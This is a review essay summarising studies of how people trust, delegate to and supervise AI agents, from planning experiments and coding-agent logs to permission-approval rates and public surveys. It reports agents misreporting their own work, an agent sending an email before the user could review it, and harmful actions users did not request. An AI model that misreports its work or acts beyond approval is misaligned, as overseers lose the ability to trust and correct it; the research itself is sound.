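People can keep some control over a large task by having the agent write a plan first. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. An agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent took it, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

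Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. For the three tasks with correct plans, between 75% and 97% judged correctly, depending on the task and how much control they had. For the three with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% did. On average, participants were right about 50% of the time, no better than if they had trusted every original plan, which would have been right on three of the six tasks.

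The currency task shows most clearly how a plausible plan can mislead. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the software could take only one action per step, so the agent missed one of them. When users couldn't edit the plan, the task failed every time, yet at most 20% of those users distrusted the plan. Distrust rose after users saw the outcome. Among people who could only watch, 11% distrusted the plan and 48% distrusted the result, but about half still accepted an exchange with a missing transaction.

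The results for the credit card task probably exaggerate over-trust. The researchers rated the agent's plan as flawed, so they counted any trust in it as a mistake. But the agent paid the bill correctly in 66% to 78% of cases, so a participant who expected it to succeed was usually right.

Giving people more control did not improve their trust judgements. Their edits to plans that were already correct made those plans slightly worse on average. Correcting individual actions helped with the trip to Japan, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. When the plan was fixed, these corrections raised success on that task from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, however, the success rate was 54% for people who could only watch and 56% for those who controlled both stages, which was not a statistically significant difference. More control also took more mental effort.

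The experiment can't show whether high stakes made people judge plans worse. The three tasks rated riskiest in a pilot study were also the three with flawed plans, so risk and plan quality changed together. Participants also had little to lose, since no real money changed hands and each good plan or correct result earned a bonus of only £0.05. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current agents, which make fewer mistakes of this kind, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

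### Deciding when an agent may act alone

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) compared delegation with advice-taking in the same people. They ran trivia tournaments where 23 experienced players in nine teams chose teammates from 16 AI agents. In one type of question, a moderator read out clues that got steadily easier, and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost five points and its chance to answer that question. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of a game, so leaving it unmuted meant letting it act before they knew what it would say. When one agent interrupted early with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, and the correct answer was Christ, its team asked to mute it immediately.

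Across 387 such decisions, teams usually let agents continue for too long. When teams muted an agent, 73% of the mutes came after the best possible moment, 9% were on time and 18% were too early. The early mutes missed the best moment by more than the late ones did, nearly ten questions on average in a game of twenty. Even so, eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on, and those eight gained 79% of the points that perfect timing could have added.

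In the other type of question, teams gave their own answer, saw the answers of two agents, and then chose a final one. Across 1,440 of these decisions, Gor and colleagues put under-reliance at only 3.7% and over-reliance at 1.5%. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, higher than the 77.6% they would have scored by choosing perfectly between the two agents on every question. Most experiments find that people with AI do worse than the better of the two alone. These teams probably did better partly because the question writers had deliberately mixed things that are hard for people with things that are hard for AI.

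The same players were therefore much better at judging answers they could see than at deciding when an agent should act unseen. The timing measure is stricter, though, because muting an agent even one question away from the ideal moment counts as a mistake, and nobody could have known that moment in advance. Agreement also misled teams when they could see the answers. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 60.7% of the time.

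When the two agents disagreed, teams chose the right one more often as the tournament went on, rising from 27% of the time to 75%. Fast feedback probably helped. A team saw the outcomes of twenty questions in one game, while a manager who delegates four large reviews a year would need five years to see that many outcomes.

### Wanting approval for actions but not for verdicts

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied how stakes and reversibility affect what people want from an agent. They asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

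| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Recommend one of three internships | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check that coursework is ready to submit | High | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

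All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, including one who had told it to send the email but expected to review it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that a user regrets something the agent did competently. They suggest the students objected because the email couldn't be unsent and another person would see it.

The researchers acknowledge that other explanations are possible. The email also got the lowest rating for success, which could have lowered trust by itself. They classed both the email and the coursework check as irreversible, although in the coursework check the agent only identified a file, which the student could still look at before submitting anything. To separate the causes, they would need to vary reversibility and visibility independently while keeping the stakes the same.

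The coursework check is the most similar of the five tasks to the payments review, because in both the agent reports whether something important is ready. The coursework check had the highest stakes of the five, but the students were no more eager to check its result than the others. They seem to have been cautious about the agent's actions but not its verdicts. A manager with the same instincts might insist on approving every email an agent sends, yet launch faulty software because the agent reported that it was ready.

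The study measured what students felt and did not test whether their trust was justified. Every task used invented documents and a test email account, so no professor received anything.

### Finished work that its owner can't explain

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave a much more substantial task to 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. Participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using a coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a hiring test that normally allows several days. The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left.

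When someone simply pasted the instructions into the agent, it tended to make a hidden mistake called label leakage, in which it made up a definition of "leaving" from some of the data and then used the same data to predict who left. For example, it might define leavers as people who attend few meetings, then predict who left by counting meetings. The resulting model appeared to be at least 90% accurate, but it had only recovered the agent's definition. The finished notebook (a document that combines code, results and commentary) still looked complete and professional.

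Of the 15 participants whose notebooks contained a trained model, 11 had this mistake, and none of the 11 noticed it, including four experts in data science. Some participants asked agents to check the work. One designer sent only two prompts and used the second to ask whether the prototype met all the requirements. The designer's notebook earned full marks for completeness but contained the leak, and the designer couldn't explain how the model worked. Checking work against the requirements can't catch a mistake that the requirements don't cover.

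Two researchers rated how much of the decision-making each person kept. People who kept more finished less of the task (a correlation of −0.59 on a scale from −1 to 1) but understood their results better (+0.73). Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who began by pasting in the instructions produced notebooks that were on average 82% complete and 51% valid, while those who began by exploring the data and splitting up the problem averaged 18% complete and 65% valid. With so few people, that difference in validity could easily be chance. The short time limit also worsened the trade-off between finishing and understanding, because nobody could both finish a job meant for several days and study it carefully.

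In the same study, people who said beforehand that they trusted AI with this kind of work were more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Their confidence apparently reflected their prior trust more than the quality of the work. Of the 12 participants without data science expertise, seven kept less control over the agent than they had said they usually would, and none kept more.

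Part of the difficulty is checking the work, whoever did it. When the same people reviewed a flawed analysis without AI, more than half caught most of the mistakes that were visible in the text. Nobody noticed that its written interpretation described a negative relationship when the numbers showed almost no relationship. To notice that, they had to compare a claim with its evidence, as people must also do to catch an agent's false report that it finished a job.

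### METR's trial with software developers

Experienced people can be wrong about how much AI helps them, even on work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They worked on large open-source projects, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to be done with or without access to AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

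| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed afterward that it had taken about 80. The slowdown appeared in working times that the developers themselves had recorded. A developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Showing the difference requires averaging over many randomly assigned tasks.

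Even on tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could choose not to use it. If they used it to save time, their mistaken belief led them to rely on tools that slowed them down, though they may have had other reasons, such as finding the work easier. Their mistake was about how much time AI saved, not whether its code was correct, so in the break-even formula it affects G, the gain from a success. A person can know exactly how often a system succeeds and still delegate too much because they overestimate the value of each success.

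The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old, so the 19% slowdown is not an estimate of how AI affects developers now. The 95% confidence interval was also wide, from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the result might not apply to other settings or later models.

A second trial by METR (2026), which began in August 2025 and reported in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up. It had data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

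METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay of $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks that forbade AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

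These problems probably hide some of the benefit, since the missing people and tasks are those for which developers expected AI to help most. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than it measured, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. A developer's refusal to work without AI shows how much they value it, but doesn't measure the time it saves. Without a reliable measurement of the speed-up, nobody can tell whether developers' sense of their own speed has become more accurate since the first trial.

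### Longer work, real losses and scope

All of these studies are small compared with the work that people now delegate.

| Study | Length of the work | What a mistake cost the participant |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Six tasks in about 30 minutes | A bonus of £0.05 |
| Gor and colleagues | About two hours of separate questions | Points and a chance at a small prize |
| Pochampally and colleagues | Five tasks in 25 to 30 minutes | Nothing |
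| Ma and colleagues | One task in 30 minutes | Nothing |
| Becker and colleagues | Separate tasks of about two hours | Extra work on their own project |

None of these experiments followed one delegation over several days, during which a person might go from checking carefully to approving everything. Only METR's developers were doing work they needed outside the study, while participants in the other experiments could abandon a bad result. However, METR asked its developers to split anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks.

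None of these experiments changed scope while keeping everything else the same, either. This is hard because longer tasks are usually more difficult too. If people accept more faulty work on large tasks, they may be checking less carefully, or the agent may be making more mistakes. To separate these explanations, a researcher could fix the agent's work in advance and vary only how it is presented to reviewers. Suppose an agent has reviewed 40 parts of a payments system and wrongly passed six of them. One group could receive 40 short reports one after another, and another group a single report on all 40, with the same findings, the same access to the code and the same total time. If the second group caught fewer of the six mistakes, scope itself would be making people worse at checking.

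Paying 150 people to take part in such an experiment for three eight-hour days each would cost $180,000 at METR's lower rate of $50 an hour. Real losses are harder to arrange than long hours, but a company could approximate them by planting faults in work that its staff are about to approve and revealing the faults just before release. The staff would decide whether to approve the work believing that any loss would be real, and the company would learn how many faults they missed.

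## Records of how people supervise AI agents at work

Companies that sell AI agents have records of millions of real sessions. Unlike participants in most experiments, the people in these sessions had deadlines and needed the results. The most detailed published records come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. Until August 2026, by default it asked permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could switch on automatic approval instead, and could interrupt the agent at any time.

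### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with around 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with around 9% among more experienced users.

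Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two rates don't show how closely anyone was watching. Even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out.

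The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study came out in mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

Independent researchers have a smaller set of records that others can inspect. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Interruptions are a small part of the supervision that logs can capture, because users objected much more often after a turn had finished. About 46% of their prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

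Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, but in SWE-chat the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. SWE-chat's volunteers are early adopters working on public projects, which may explain some of the difference.

### Less human involvement in complex tasks

Anthropic also sampled tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, from the public API that other companies use to build Claude into their products. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

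One explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks. If each request takes ten seconds to read, approving 2,000 actions takes more than five hours, compared with less than a minute for five actions. A sensible user might check the plan and the finished work instead. Anthropic favours this explanation, and adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

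A more worrying explanation is that people see an agent do well on small tasks and so trust it on large ones, where they have never checked its work. Supervision would then be weakest on long tasks, where agents fail most often.

If users were only changing how they supervised, they would check the finished work more carefully as tasks became more complex. Anthropic can't test this, because it can't link separate API calls into sessions or see what customers review afterwards. The 67% figure may also be too high, because Claude classified the data and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

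*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found no sign that those who grant more autonomy compensate by taking more care elsewhere. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access. Carefully reviewing the finished code was not clearly linked to carefully approving actions either. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

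In the survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The data are self-reported, the sample wasn't random, and the safety-critical group may use agents more heavily. Still, the survey supports the worrying explanation more than it supports Anthropic's.

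### The claim that people grant too little autonomy

Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, many users under-trust their agents. Part of the evidence is that the 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, but Anthropic would expect jumps at each model release if capability were the only limit. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

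Both results show that autonomy was growing, but not that it lagged behind capability. The smooth rise could come from users slowly learning to trust existing models, or from a better product and more ambitious projects. The models also improved while the staff intervened less, so their trust may only have kept pace with the models' improvement.

Anthropic also mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with 50% success, while the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The company acknowledges that these figures aren't comparable. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, so an agent that did five hours of human work in 40 minutes would record a 40-minute turn. A turn also ends whenever the agent asks a question or the user interrupts, so one job can take many turns.

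Whether people grant too little autonomy also depends on how much harm a failure would do. If success follows the log-logistic curve, a model that succeeds on 50% of five-hour tasks would reach the 95.2% that the payments review needs only on tasks of about 15 minutes or less. People could therefore be giving the same model too little freedom on a hobby project and too much on payments software. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the API actions as irreversible, so there may be plenty of work where people could try granting more autonomy at little risk, though an average over all users can't show which work that is.

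Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it earns more when people delegate more. The same study advises against rules that would require people to approve every action. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, who also sell AI, similarly argue that models can do more than people ask of them. The conclusion could still be true, but outsiders can't examine the private sessions it is based on.

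OpenAI's records suggest that users have become more ambitious since then. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* adds that in May, over 70% of users requested a task of more than an hour. Like METR's estimates, these are in human working time, but they count the tasks people requested, whether or not Codex completed them correctly.

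People who run several agents at once have less time to supervise each one. In one week in June, 28.6% of the OpenAI staff who used Codex ran at least five agents at once at some point. Someone who did that for an hour could give each agent at most 12 minutes of attention on average. About two thirds of outside users never ran two at once, so OpenAI's staff are far from typical. The Next Web noted that no independent party had verified the company's usage figures.

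### Who makes the decisions, and who succeeds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines what people delegate in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

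People who keep the planning decisions for themselves don't necessarily control the result, because an agent's decision during execution, such as skipping a file in the payments review, can make the verdict false.

The model also rated each user's expertise in the task at hand. An accountant who has never programmed could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce. Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts also succeeded more often:

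| Rated expertise | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

"Verified" success means that the model found firm evidence that the user achieved their goal, such as passing tests or code saved to the project. The success rates adjust for differences in the type and value of the work. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

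People who delegated more per prompt were therefore more likely to succeed, as one would expect if trust were well calibrated. But the measures of expertise and success overlap. The expertise rating depended partly on what users asked Claude to verify, so someone who asked for tests could score higher on expertise and also produce the evidence needed for verified success. A user's explicit confirmation could also count as evidence, even if the user was mistaken. Anthropic didn't observe what happened to the work after the session.

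### Does a 97% approval rate mean inattention?

In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default to "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews actions and blocks risky ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and suggests that many were clicking through reflexively.

The approval rate alone can't show this. Suppose two users each receive 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous:

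| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Other requests rejected | 290 | 299 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

When dangerous requests are this rare, catching them barely changes the approval rate, so researchers need to know how users respond to requests known to be dangerous. It would also help to know how long users look at each request and whether they reject risky ones more often than routine ones.

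Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers by replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline is strong evidence of inattention, because the planted commands were dangerous whenever they appeared. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify its new default.

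Most requests are probably also harmless. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a similar automatic check in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and many routine actions never reach it. People have less reason to read each request when nearly all are fine. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, reading each request takes ten seconds, and the reader catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, then catching one takes about 20 hours of reading. That could be worthwhile for a bank's live systems but not for a hobby project with a backup.

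Even an attentive user may be unable to tell what a request will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request didn't show how the command would affect the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may look harder at plans because plans are easier to understand, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

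### Reviewing code written by agents

Code review has the same ambiguity. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

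Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers often comment to ask for changes, so an equally careful reviewer would comment less on better code. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. So the reviewers may have been correctly adjusting their trust or starting to trust the agents too much.

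### Beliefs and results that logs don't capture

In SWE-chat, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new potential security flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all of the code, and 0.15 when the agent and the user shared the writing. Users objected to the agent's work about equally often in both cases, so the amount of supervision in a log is a poor indication of whether the result is safe. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner can raise false alarms. Users also kept more of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean the code was better or that users examined it less.

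Anthropic's August announcement reports that, among sessions the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But flagged sessions aren't a sample of ordinary work, and people who use auto mode may do different work from those who don't.

Successful deception is especially hard to find in a log. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what an agent had done. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work. The method can't count false reports that developers believed, because they had no reason to object, so a session in which an agent completely misled its user can look like one that went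 well.

Logs don't record what users believed. Anthropic describes the gradual rise in automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. One manager might be 99% sure of an agent, while another is only 60% sure but has a launch that afternoon. Both might turn on automatic approval and accept the agent's verdict that the work is ready. Their logs would look the same, even if one company's customers were later charged twice.

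## Surveys of public trust set against measured reliability

Surveys can measure beliefs that usage logs don't record. However, the usual question, some version of "do you trust AI?", can't reveal over-trust because it doesn't specify a task, a system or a standard. The manager from the earlier sections might answer it with grammar checks or the payments review in mind, and might picture either a coding agent or a free chatbot. A "yes" might mean that the manager expects AI to be right 70% of the time, or 99%. Researchers can't tell whether that trust is too high or too low unless they can convert the answer into an expected success rate on a known task.

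### General questions about trust

In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited. Concern does not necessarily mean low trust, because someone who expects AI to do their job very well has a good reason to be concerned about it.

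The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) came closer to measuring the success rate people expect when it asked them in March how often they could trust information generated by AI. The choices were almost all of the time, most of the time, only some of the time and hardly ever. "Most of the time" could mean anything from 51% to about 95%. AI would be barely worth using for a grammar check at 51%, and almost good enough for the payments review at 95%. The question also covered everything AI generates, from recipes to legal advice.

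*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The second figure is more informative because it describes behaviour rather than a general attitude, but neither figure measures over-trust. Skipping a check can be sensible, and the survey is too broad to separate low-stakes tasks, such as a lunch invitation, from high-stakes ones, such as a contract.

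Use of AI has risen while opinions of it have stayed poor. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of US adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports rising use and low trust, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) describes Americans as deeply sceptical, although about a quarter use chatbots daily. These findings can be consistent, since a system that is often wrong can still be useful when its mistakes do little harm.

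In a May 2026 poll from *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 39% of US users of language models said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves. They may have been worried about losing the habit of thinking, which could happen even if every answer were right.

### Forecasts by the public and by Anthropic's staff

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). About 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

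Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mainly about how fast it will improve. That difference doesn't show that the staff over-trust AI or that the public under-trusts it. Nobody can check the forecasts until 2030, and someone can be wrong about 2030 while knowing exactly how far to rely on today's systems. The staff know more about AI than most people, but they also have a financial interest in its progress.

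Sacher and colleagues also asked people who already used AI at work how much time it saved them. For tasks AI suits well, 26% of the public and 59% of the staff said a task took a quarter of the time or less. Both groups could be right, because they do different work, but the developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so both could also be wrong. Even an accurate estimate of time saved wouldn't measure reliability, because an agent can finish the payments review in a hundredth of the time and still miss the double charges.

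### What people would hand to an agent

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 specific uses of AI agents, such as booking travel or suggesting a diagnosis from symptoms, across nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen use from each area, which produced 2,601 sets of ratings.

The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it "could do this task for you completely". They chose "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time. They wanted to hand over the whole task in 25% of the communication scenarios, but in only about 10% of those on physical health and on mental health.

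These answers are a poor guide to trust because the question has people imagine a system that can do the job. Someone who thinks today's agents book the wrong flight half the time could still answer "the entire amount". The answers measure what people would like to delegate if the system worked. That is useful to a company designing agents, but it can't be too high or too low for an agent's actual reliability, as trust can.

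Wheeler and colleagues measured trust separately, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The average was 3.02 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and an AI working together. With other factors held constant, people who trusted the agent one point more scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale for how much they wanted to delegate to it. But a trust rating of 3 doesn't correspond to any success rate, and the researchers did not test an agent on the 45 tasks.

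People rated how much each task affected their own long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. Neither rating predicted how much they wanted to delegate the task once the researchers had adjusted for trust and other factors. This doesn't show that people ignored the stakes, because they may have given the agent a lower trust rating when the stakes were high, and adjusting for trust would then hide the effect. A task can also matter a great deal even if a mistake would do little harm, for example because the mistake is easy to spot and correct.

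Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want agents to do the work while a human keeps the final say. Their evidence that people want the final say is fairly thin. When they asked people to describe how they would want the AI to do each task, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept some review, approval or control for the person, though others may have taken approval for granted. The sample also wasn't typical of the country, because everyone had used AI before and 62% had a positive attitude to it.

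### What technical workers think they gain

Surveys that ask workers about productivity have a similar problem. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. Several questions measured the value of their work instead of its speed. For example, METR asked how many equally skilled people without access to AI a team would have to hire to replace the respondent.

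The median estimates were a gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and a gain in speed of 3 times. METR expected the gain in speed to be larger because AI makes it quick to do low-value tasks. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may have had little need for one.

METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it studied, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in its first trial had misjudged their own speed. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions, and judged that the two whose public output it could see had both overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so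 enthusiasts may be over-represented.

The answers were fairly consistent with each other, but consistent answers can still be wrong, so testing their accuracy requires comparing them with a measurement. METR's respondents later estimated their gain in March 2025 at a median of 1.3 times. In METR's trial from early 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI, which means they worked at about 0.84 times their usual speed.

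This pairing suggests that the respondents overestimated their gains, but not by how much. The two groups contained different people, and the survey respondents reported on value while the trial measured time. The trial's developers were also working on projects they knew extremely well, where AI may help least.

An overestimate like this could change whether the payments review is worth delegating. If a correct review is really worth $2,500 instead of $5,000, the break-even point rises from 95.2% to 97.6%, and a manager who delegates to a system that is right 96% of the time loses money.

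### How to measure the gap across a society

To find out whether a population over-trusts AI, researchers would have to ask about the same thing that they test:

1. Choose a class of task and define success. "Questions about how to vote in your state" is narrow enough to test, but "information" isn't. The definition has to settle whether an answer that is correct but leaves out a deadline counts as a success.
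2. Ask a representative sample for an expected success rate. One possible wording is "If people in your state asked the chatbot you know best 100 questions about how to vote, how many would it answer correctly and completely?" The sample should include people who don't use AI, since some of them may avoid it because they under-trust it.
3. Measure the real rate in the same weeks, with the same versions and settings that people use and the questions they actually ask.
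4. Compare the two rates for each group of people, using the reliability of the systems that group uses.
5. Repeat both measurements as systems change.

The simplest measure of a group's gap is its average expected rate minus the measured rate, but an average can hide large errors. Suppose a chatbot is right 85% of the time and the break-even point, above which it is worth using, is 80%. If half of the group expects 70% and the other half expects 100%, the average gap is zero, yet the first half would wrongly refuse to use the chatbot and the second half would use it without seeing any need to check. Researchers should also report how many people expect a rate on the wrong side of the break-even point.

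Repeating the measurement matters because trust can rise more slowly than reliability. If people's average estimate of a system's reliability rises from 75% to 78% while its actual reliability rises from 70% to 85%, they go from over-trusting it by 5 points to under-trusting it by 7. A poll that tracked only trust would show a small increase, which might lead a commentator to warn that people were becoming too trusting.

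This procedure is practical for short tasks. To measure a success rate near 85% to within 2 percentage points, researchers need about 1,200 independent answers from each system. For jobs like the payments review, they might manage 100, and an expert would have to judge each one. The margin of error would then be about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a 20-point gap between trust and reliability, but not the 3-point gap that turned the manager's expected gain into a loss.

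### Driving

Self-driving taxis have an unusually detailed record. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, examined insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. There were nine claims for property damage and two for injury, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The researchers came from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, so the study isn't independent of Waymo, although outsiders make the claims and Waymo can't choose which ones to count.

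In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, about six in ten US drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and only 13% said they would trust one. Comparing these answers with Waymo's record may make under-trust look more severe than it is, because AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, while the claims come from one company's cars in places it had chosen to serve. A driver in a snowy town with no Waymo service has little reason to apply the record to a car there.

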